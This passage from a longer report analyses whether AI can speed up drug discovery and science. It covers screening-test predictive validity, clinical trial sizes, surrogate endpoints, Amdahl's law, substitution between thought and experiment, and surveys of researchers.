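Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose almost a hundredfold. Yet in the 1980s and 1990s chemists learned to make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year, and machines have since cut the cost of testing compounds against a protein about tenfold. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tried to explain why the extra testing achieved so little.

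In their model, every candidate has two scores, one from a laboratory test and one for how well it would do in patients. Both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from the average. The correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. If a candidate's laboratory score is y, then

likely score in patients = ρ × y, give or take √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to become a drug, which means a patient score of at least 3.09. The laboratory advances only candidates that score above a cut-off on its test. If that cut-off is also 3.09, the laboratory has to screen about 1,000 candidates to find one that passes. If laboratory and patient scores have a correlation of 0.5, a candidate at the cut-off will probably score about 1.5 in patients, give or take 0.87, so its chance of reaching 3.09 is under 4%. The table gives the chance of success at the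 cut-off for tests with other correlations and for stricter cut-offs, which require more screening.

| Correlation with success in patients | 1 in 1,000 passes | 1 in 10,000 passes | 1 in 100,000 passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 7.8% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 6.1% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 72% | 96% |

Mass screening helps much only if the test is already good. With the weakest test, screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the chance from 0.6% to 1.1%. Improving the correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 does the same with no extra screening. When the correlation is around 0.5, raising it by 0.1 helps about as much as screening ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley find similar trade-offs over much of the range they studied, and they think most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as small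 or impossible to know.

Several mediocre tests in a row don't replace one good test. Scannell and Bosley simulated a search in which a tenth of the candidates were good and each test passed the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened. Finding one took 33 candidates with two tests at 0.7 and 70 with three at 0.6, because each imperfect test rejects some good candidates. The candidates that passed the single test were also more likely to be good. Adding a second test can even make the selection worse if its results agree closely with the first test's but poorly with results in patients. For example, two tests on the same line of cells may both select compounds that work only in those cells.

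Scannell and Bosley suspect that tests have got worse on average because researchers stop using a good test once it has led to a good treatment, then move on to diseases that have only poor tests. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors tried few compounds but often gave them to patients early, which was slow and highly predictive. Scannell and Bosley's explanation is plausible but hard to check, because nobody has measured the predictive validity of most tests, old or new.

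The model counts against the idea that AI can speed up medicine simply by producing more candidates, but it supports the view that good judgement can replace trials. A researcher who recognises that one test has a correlation of 0.6 and another 0.5 can choose the better one and get about the same result with a tenth of the screening. Scannell and Bosley believe experienced scientists often have a sense of which tests to trust, and they advise following it even if that means screening a tenth as many candidates.

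A better reasoner may still struggle to know which laboratory test to trust. Comparing tests requires drugs that have results both in the laboratory and in patients. When the correlation between the two sets of results is near 0.5, its standard error is about 0.75 ÷ √n, where n is the number of drugs, so telling 0.5 from 0.6 with reasonable confidence requires more than 200 drugs. There are only about 1,000 approved drugs across all diseases. Failed drugs could also be used if companies shared their results. Without enough drugs to compare, the reasoner has to judge a test by how closely its biology resembles the disease, which requires understanding the disease.

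### How AI-designed drugs have done in patients

So far, AI has mostly improved the molecules. The high hit rates in antibody design measure binding, which is only an early filter. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, notes that databases list more than a million molecules known to act on biological targets, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. He also cites Daphne Koller, the founder of the drug company insitro, who says AI is getting good at designing molecules, but often for the wrong targets. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs under development in 2024 involved just 37 targets.

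The clinical results fit Koller's view, though the numbers are small:

| | Phase I success | Phase II success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs from AI-focused companies, to the end of 2023 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, latest three years | 75% | Level with similar programmes without AI |
| Industry averages | 40% to 65% | 29% to about 40% |

The counts in the top row come from an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises. The newer figures come from Roland's *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026). Roland calls the group of programmes "relatively small" without giving its size, and says there are still too few Phase III results to analyse.

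With 21 successes out of 24, the true Phase I success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%. With 4 successes out of 10, the Phase II rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares the 40% Phase II rate with an industry average of 29%. The difference could be due to chance, because ten drugs with a true success rate of 29% would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

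*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a likely reason for the difference between the phases. Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which depends on its chemistry, while Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. Andreas Bender and colleagues doubt that much can be learned about AI even from the Phase I results. According to the summary of their argument in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, most of these programmes used established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

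The most advanced candidate, the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, relies on established biology. It blocks the protein TYK2, as does Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, which had already shown that this approach works. Taylor (2026) reports in *Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown* that zasocitinib beat Sotyktu in a head-to-head Phase III trial. An FDA decision on zasocitinib is due in early 2027, and no AI-discovered drug has full FDA approval yet. AIAIAI.FYI notes that it is disputed whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

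Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test of whether AI can pick targets, because AI helped find both the target and the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China, in which patients tolerated the drug well and the benefit rose with the dose. The trial divided those patients among four groups, so the result is promising but far from conclusive. Other candidates have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that Exscientia avoided some trials by stopping one programme after a competitor's data suggested that the drug would do little.

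Raising the Phase I success rate only slightly reduces the number of patients needed for trials, because Phase I trials are small. Suppose the three phases enroll 60, 300 and 2,000 patients per drug, and 50%, 30% and 60% of drugs pass them. Each drug that passes all three then requires about 5,700 patients, including those in trials of drugs that fail. Raising the Phase I rate to 75% cuts that number by 4%, while doubling the Phase II rate to 60% cuts it by 21%. Shaywitz, Bender, Scannell and others also found in their own model that the greatest gains would come from improving clinical success, especially around Phase II.

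### Would better drugs make clinical trials shorter?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether the benefit is real. A drug that works very well can be approved much faster. He says the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. He thinks medicine could still progress very rapidly if each drug took about a year from start to finish. He also hopes AI will produce cell and animal tests that better predict results in humans, the improvement Scannell and Bosley consider most valuable.

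Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project to campaign for faster trials, disagrees in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She quotes Amodei as saying in an interview that trials will take one year. In the official transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes the one-year figure, and Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The error hardly affects her argument, because Amodei's essay contains the same figure.

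Teslo's main point is that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. AI may improve the chance of success, but the trial's speed depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for the disease to take its course, all of which a company has to do even for a good drug.

Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it well in rats by removing their ovaries, and drugs that protect the rats' bones usually protect people's too. Osteoporosis drugs therefore succeed in Phase III 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for all drugs. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

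By the measure from the start of the report, learning whether an average Phase III drug succeeds provides 0.98 bits of information. For an osteoporosis drug the figure is 0.64 bits, and it would fall to 0.08 if AI raised the chance of success to 99%. The company would then learn very little from its 10,000-patient trial, but would still need the trial to convince everyone else that the drug works.

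A regulator could in principle accept the 99% figure and skip the trial, but it would need to know the figure was right. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a model's prediction is not evidence that a drug will help patients, and that regulators should test whether a model is credible for each specific decision. A company could show this by comparing many predictions with trial results, but it would have to run many trials before it could skip any.

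Teslo also doubts that AI predictions will become that certain without more data from people. She distinguishes large trials that confirm a drug works from small early ones whose main purpose is to learn how the drug and the disease behave in people. AI systems for drug development have been trained mostly on data from cells and animals. Researchers need to run more of the early trials to improve these systems' predictions, even though the predictions are supposed to replace such trials.

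### How many fractures a trial has to count

Osteoporosis trials are large because fractures are rare, and a patient who never has one tells researchers little. With two groups of equal size, the number of fractures the trial needs is approximately

fractures needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln r)²

where r is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as its power. If the drug prevents 30% of fractures, r is 0.7 and the trial needs about 247 fractures.

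Suppose 1% of untreated patients and 0.7% of patients on the drug have a fracture each year, so the average over both groups is 0.85%. Collecting 247 fractures then takes 247 ÷ 0.0085, or about 29,000 patient-years, equivalent to following 10,000 people for almost three years. This is the low end of what Teslo describes. Real trials are often larger, for example because they aim for more than 80% power or because patients drop out.

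| Fractures the drug prevents | Fractures needed | Patient-years | Time with 10,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2,829 | 298,000 | 30 years |
| 30% | 247 | 29,000 | 2.9 years |
| 50% | 66 | 8,800 | 11 months |
| 80% | 13 | 2,200 | 3 months |

Success rate and speed are therefore more closely linked than Teslo suggests. AI can make a trial much shorter by making the drug more effective, but the trial takes just as long if AI only makes the drug more likely to work. A reader replying to her on the Asimov Press site similarly argued that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy after a few months, nobody would need fifteen years of studies to see that the drug worked.

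The Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly a clinical trial can produce results under favourable conditions. Pfizer and BioNTech's Phase III trial had about 43,000 participants, and in under four months there were 162 cases of the disease in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The trial was quick because the vaccine worked very well and infections were common. Even so, the first authorisations were for emergency use, and the FDA did not grant full approval until August 2021.

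Other factors would slow the trial of even an excellent osteoporosis drug. Bone takes months to rebuild, so the drug can't prevent many fractures in its first weeks. Each successful drug also makes the next trial longer, because the patients may already be taking it. If the standard drug halves the fracture rate and the new one prevents 30% of the remaining fractures, the trial still needs 247 fractures, but they occur half as often, so it takes 58,000 patient-years.

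Safety testing also sets a minimum size and length for trials. Doctors have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. If a side effect takes two years to appear, a trial has to follow patients for two years to detect it, however well the drug works. Doctors might accept some unknown risks in a drug that cures a deadly cancer, but those risks are harder to accept in a pill that prevents fractures, because the people taking it are healthy and have more to lose.

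Choosing the right patients can reduce the patient-years a trial needs as much as a better drug can. Enrolling people with three times the usual fracture rate cuts the 29,000 patient-years to 9,700. If the drug prevents 30% of fractures in half of all patients and does nothing for the rest, it prevents only 15% overall, and the trial takes about 129,000 patient-years. Enrolling only the half who respond would bring that back to 29,000. This saving depends entirely on knowing who will respond, and Koller hopes better biology will provide that knowledge. The result would apply only to the kind of patient who took part, though.

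### Stopping early and sharing a control group

Researchers can check a clinical trial's results before the end and stop early if the drug clearly works or clearly doesn't. But chance can make a useless drug look effective for a while. If researchers look five times and stop whenever a result passes the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug will appear to work about 14% of the time. Adaptive trials avoid this by setting the rules in advance, including much stricter thresholds for the early looks. With a common plan of five looks, a trial of a drug that works as expected needs about a fifth fewer events on average than a trial without early looks, or around 200 fractures instead of 247.

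Adaptive trials can also drop a failing drug or dose and assign new patients to the others. Teslo mentions early stopping but doesn't consider it a general solution for slow trials. She is right, because saving a fifth is useful but wouldn't shorten a three-year trial to one year.

Testing several drugs together reduces the number of patients further. Suppose five companies each compare a drug with a placebo, using 500 patients in each group. They need 5,000 patients. If they share one placebo group of 500, they need 3,000. If they enlarge the shared group to about 810, they can shrink each drug group to about 360 without losing precision, for a total of roughly 2,600, just over half the original number. However, an unusually healthy or unhealthy placebo group would then distort all five comparisons.

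Britain's RECOVERY trial used this design in 2020 to test several treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19. About three months after enrolling its first patient, it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 23% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 26% of those on usual care. The benefit was modest, so Amodei's explanation doesn't account for the trial's speed. The trial was fast because deaths were common and came within weeks, and because hospitals enrolled thousands of patients using very simple procedures.

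Teslo argues that much of the delay elsewhere is organisational. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, and industry leaders told her that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Roland reports that drug development as a whole slowed in 2025, partly because companies took longer to enrol patients and left longer gaps between trials. AI could help with both by finding suitable patients and preparing documents, but it hasn't yet made the industry faster. Amodei also wants regulators to change, and told Patel he worries that new drugs will jam an approval process designed for drugs that barely work.

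### Surrogate endpoints

The largest savings come from using surrogate endpoints. These are early measurements, such as bone density, that stand in for the outcomes patients care about, such as fractures. Every patient's bone density can be measured, so every patient provides information. Suppose a drug raises bone density by 3% relative to placebo over two years, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Detecting this effect takes about 56 patients, instead of the more than 10,000 needed to detect an effect on fractures. Researchers would still have to treat thousands of patients to find rare side effects, but they could learn much sooner whether a drug was worth that effort.

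A drug may improve a measurement without helping the patient. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of women's spines by about 35% over four years. Women on fluoride had about as many new spinal fractures as women on placebo, and three times as many fractures elsewhere, apparently because the new bone was dense but weak.

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with placebo. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Although irregular heartbeats did predict death, suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely.

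A good surrogate therefore has to predict which patients will fall ill, and a drug's effect on the surrogate also has to predict its effect on the illness. Researchers can check the second requirement only with trials that measured both effects. The battery researchers had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they first needed cells that had run to failure. For bone density, the evidence was scattered among the companies that had run the trials, and Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density qualified as an endpoint. She blames the delay on poor access to data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process, not on the science.

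Shaywitz, who once worked on surrogate measurements at the drug company Merck, says that even persuading colleagues to cancel a project based on one took a lot of evidence, and that regulators demand far more. Companies also have little reason to pay for that evidence, because their competitors can use a proven surrogate too.

Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepts surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours, and the study attributed the difference in investment to the shorter trials that surrogates allow. Better surrogates could therefore make each result cheaper to obtain while increasing the total number of clinical trials.

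Researchers need a surrogate most for ageing, Kelly's favourite example, because a trial that waits for people to die of old age takes decades. Amodei thinks reliable biological markers of ageing may be the most important missing tool. AI might find candidate markers without any new waiting, using stored blood samples from people whose later health is already on record. But those samples can show only which markers are associated with a long life. To learn whether a drug that changes a marker also lengthens life, researchers would need at least some long trials.

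## From fewer trials to faster research

Even with a good marker of ageing, a drug company would have to run some long trials, and all the work that depends on their results would have to wait. Other fields have similar delays. A laboratory that needs a sixth as many trials seldom finishes its project in a sixth of the time, because projects also involve work that better planning doesn't shorten.

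### A ten-year project

Suppose a project takes three years of thinking, five years of trials run one after another, and two years of building and approval. Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up some of these parts but not others. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, made the argument in 1967 about programs that benefit only partly from extra processors:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ sum of (each part's share of the time ÷ that part's speedup)

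If thinking were instant, the first part would drop to zero, leaving 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or about 1.4. The table also shows the result if the project needs one-sixth as many rounds of trials.

| | Thinking | Trials | Building and approval | Total years | Times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1.4 |
| A sixth of the rounds | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
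| Both | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Both, with building and approval halved | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

Together, the two changes speed up the project by more than the product of their separate gains (1.4 × 1.7, or about 2.4), because trials take up a larger share of the project once the thinking time is gone. With both changes, the project takes 2.8 years, two of which go to building and approval. Halving the time for building and approval would then save a year, compared with ten months from eliminating every remaining trial.

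The factor of six is the median saving that Adesiji and colleagues reported for self-driving laboratories, mostly in comparison with choosing experiments at random. If better planning only halved the rounds a capable researcher needs, and thinking were instant, the project would take 4.5 years, which is 2.2 times faster.

### Amodei's five limits

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add if everything else stayed the same. Extra pilots, for example, add little to an air force that has run out of planes. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks the same about intelligence. He calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence" and names five things that could keep it low. He also suggests ways round some of them:

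| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their theories | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | None for chaos, but new tools can isolate one effect in a living cell |
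| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or create places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

The second example is much like Kelly's collider. Kelly and Amodei agree about it but differ on what happens later. Amodei expects these limits to constrain intelligence heavily at first, but he expects intelligence to get around most of them over time. A new instrument can change how long a trial takes and how much researchers learn from it, so the minimum number of trials a field needs can fall, even though no planner could have gone below that minimum with the old equipment.

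His forecast for biology rests on such instruments and methods. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often. He gives three main reasons. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. And many began as small projects nobody thought promising, so a lack of money did not hold them back.

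CRISPR, his example of a late discovery, only partly supports his argument. About 25 years passed between the first sighting of the repeats and their use for editing genes, but biologists spent some of that time collecting the viral DNA sequences they needed to work out what the repeats were for, and then testing the idea on bacteria. Repeated success can also have other causes, since a scientist with one famous discovery can more easily get good equipment and students.

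Amodei concludes that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent because running more projects at once can increase total progress without shortening any one project. Suppose every cure takes four rounds of trials, each lasting a year. A thousand teams working in parallel would produce no cures in the first three years and a thousand at the end of the fourth. Amodei thinks experiments need an "irreducible" number of repetitions, but that many projects could go through them at the same time. A field can therefore speed up much more than any project in it, provided it gets the extra laboratories.

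Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, replied in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) that human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints will slow progress more than Amodei expects. Biomedical funding is one example. According to Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals need years of revision first. AI can help write proposals, but if it helps everyone write more of them, the queue for review will get longer.

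### Can thought replace experiments?

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each needs the other. Their standard formula for this is the constant-elasticity production function. For research it looks like this:

output = [a × Tʳ + (1 − a) × Eʳ]^(1/r)

T is the amount of thought and E the amount of experimentation, both set to 1 today, and a is the weight of thought. The number r describes how well one can replace the other. Economists usually write it as ρ, and often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − r), instead. If r is negative, the first term approaches zero as thought increases without limit, so output can't rise above (1 − a)^(1/r) unless experimentation increases too.

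In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, calculates this ceiling with the two inputs weighted equally. The last column of the table uses the same formula for the ten-year project, where thought has a weight of 30%.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if thought has half the weight | Ceiling if thought has 30% |
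| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 5.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 35 |
| 0 | 1 | None | None |

The 1.4 in the top row is also the project's speedup from instant thinking. When r is −1, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, in which faster thought saves only the time spent thinking. That is close to Kelly's position. Values of r nearer zero mean that thought can also replace some experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

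Published estimates of r run from about −1.2 to −0.15, so for an even split the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to 100. None of these estimates is for research. A commonly quoted elasticity of 0.7 comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, and describes how easily factories can substitute between workers and machines. Davidson points out that most estimates cover short periods, in which the ratio of labour to capital changes perhaps twofold. Using them to predict what happens when thought becomes a million times more plentiful means applying the formula far outside the range economists have tested.

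Davidson's subject is AI research, where an experiment means training or running a program and the scarce input is computing power. He thinks r is probably between −0.2 and 0 there, for several reasons. Factory estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a small survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. Over longer periods, people also reorganise their work to suit whatever has become plentiful. A more efficient program also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the amount of experimentation isn't fixed.

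Only some of these reasons apply to physical research. A biologist who understands cells better can choose better trials, but can't make the cells divide twice as fast. The closest parallel is the battery test that researchers shortened from 40 days to four, but they first needed battery cells that had run to failure. Reorganising a physical laboratory also means buying or building equipment, which could take years, while Davidson imagines AI systems reorganising their software research in days or weeks.

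A reader's comment on Davidson's essay criticizes the formula by applying it to a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, who thinks slowly. The formula would imply that adding billions of brilliant colleagues could make progress only about four times faster, which is absurd. Applied to a company with today's staff and a single abacus, it would also imply that modern computers could hardly help. A ceiling therefore means little unless one knows which input is scarce at the start. More thought may add less than the table suggests in a field such as osteoporosis, where good candidates already exist but must go through trials with 10,000 patients. It may add more in a field like gravity before 1915, when the records were already available and the missing input was an idea.

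### Weak links and strong ones

Models of "weak links" treat all the tasks in a process as complements, so the slowest-improving task holds back the rest. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) cite two such results for the whole economy. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%, even if machines could do an unlimited amount of it. This follows from Amdahl's law, since 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. Jones and Christopher Tonetti also modelled gradual automation and found that output would be only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40.

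Agrawal and colleagues model scientific productivity as the product of productivity at four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They warn that experiments and clinical trials may limit the overall gain for a long time. Because the stages are multiplied, a tenfold improvement in forming ideas would raise output tenfold even if testing didn't improve. But that stage depends on the chance of finding a workable idea, which can't exceed 100%, so a team that already succeeds half the time can at most double its output by getting better at forming ideas.

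Davidson suggests the opposite, that research has several possible routes and needs only the best of them. Each view fits some physical research. Someone who wants to know a protein's shape can search old data, run a prediction or do an experiment, and one good route is enough. A new drug has to pass through every stage, so the company still has to recruit patients however good the molecule is. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds that AI can still improve the choice of the next experiment when physical work limits the speed of research. That improvement moves a project from the second row of the ten-year table to the fourth.

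Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has built a model to quantify the idea behind Amodei's phrase. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he argues that the speedup in any field depends mainly on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. He was also a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which combined records of 207,000 research sessions with an economic model.

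Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that if AI did all the non-physical work, output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and statistics, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. If current AI were widely adopted, its model predicts 1.96 times the output in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry. These scenarios assume a fixed research budget and don't fully count equipment and materials.

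Amdahl's law would limit the speedup in the laboratory sciences to 2.5 times (1 ÷ 0.4), so the model presumably lets reasoning replace some physical work. It also assumes that robots don't take over any of the physical work. The gap between fields arises because AI can design, test and revise software thousands of times entirely on a computer, while drugs and chips need physical tests, as Oettl (2026) describes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*.

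### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists are already noticing this gap. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would make their work about 1.2 times faster. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

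Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the main obstacle had moved to a later stage of research for 44% of the scientists. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that physical experiments or data collection held back nearly a quarter of the scientists, and close to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

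The survey supports Kelly's view that ideas alone don't produce discoveries, but it doesn't show that AI fails to reduce trials per answer. Suppose a laboratory has ten new ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the ideas to 20 and better planning lets the laboratory test 12, the backlog grows by eight a month, even though the laboratory is answering 50% more questions. The scientists also judged their own backlogs, and Hall notes that the sample came from online panels and may have included too many frequent users of AI.

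A long list of hypotheses is useful if researchers can tell which ones are good. Suppose the value of hypotheses follows a bell curve. A laboratory that could rank them perfectly and test only the best one would expect a value 1.5 standard deviations above average from a list of ten, and 2.5 from a list of 100. If its ranking had a correlation of only 0.5 with the true values, it would expect 0.8 and 1.3. Scannell and Bosley make the same point about drug candidates. Codreanu told Gamble that his team hadn't measured the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

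About half of the scientists said that AI encourages them to choose safer projects. They could then learn less from their trials, because more trials would succeed but an expected success provides less information.

Even so, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of scientists surveyed for OpenAI expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the 250 respondents were predicting what would happen to a hypothetical discovery, so the figure measures expectations.

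### Why the total number of trials may rise

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. Better planning could have the same effect on experiments. Suppose a trial costs $1,000 and an answer is worth $20,000 to a laboratory. A question that takes 30 trials would cost $30,000 to answer, so the laboratory wouldn't pursue it. If better planning cut that to ten trials, the answer would cost $10,000, and the laboratory would run ten trials where it would have run none.

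If trials per question fall to a third, the total number of trials rises only if researchers ask more than three times as many questions. A laboratory with a fixed budget and a fixed price per trial will run the same number of trials as before and answer three times as many questions. For the total to rise, either trials must get cheaper or someone must spend more on them. More plentiful reasoning encourages such spending if it complements experiments, meaning that it makes each trial more useful.

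Genome sequencing is the clearest case of trials becoming more numerous as they became cheaper. The Human Genome Project spent 13 years producing essentially one human genome. The cost of sequencing has since fallen by several orders of magnitude, and UK Biobank, a British health study, has sequenced the genomes of about 490,000 volunteers. The pattern is less consistent where thought or computing replaced part of the physical work. Boeing's use of wind tunnels fell by about half while its engineers examined far more cases, and laboratories determine protein structures at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold.

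There is little direct evidence on recent AI, but one experiment tested its effect on the number of projects researchers start. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), the company offered 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to its coding agent, Claude Code. Six months later, they had started 14% more empirical projects than colleagues who got no free access, but had not produced more papers. The extra projects may still lead to papers, since six months is a short time to finish one. However, most social science needs no laboratory, and the experiment measured projects started rather than trials run.

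If more trials share the same equipment, everyone waits longer. Suppose an instrument can handle ten samples a week, and samples arrive at random. In a standard queueing model, the average time from arrival to result is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) weeks. This average is half a week when eight samples arrive each week, and two weeks when 9.5 arrive. About a fifth more samples would therefore quadruple the delay, which could cancel much of the time each project saved by needing fewer rounds.

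AI companies are now investing in experimental capacity. Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). A month earlier, Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) had introduced a common way for AI agents to operate microscopes, robot arms and other instruments. Connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months, and the company says the standard cuts this to hours or minutes and makes it easier to run experiments around the clock. That would let existing instruments handle more samples, but it wouldn't shorten a week-long cell culture.
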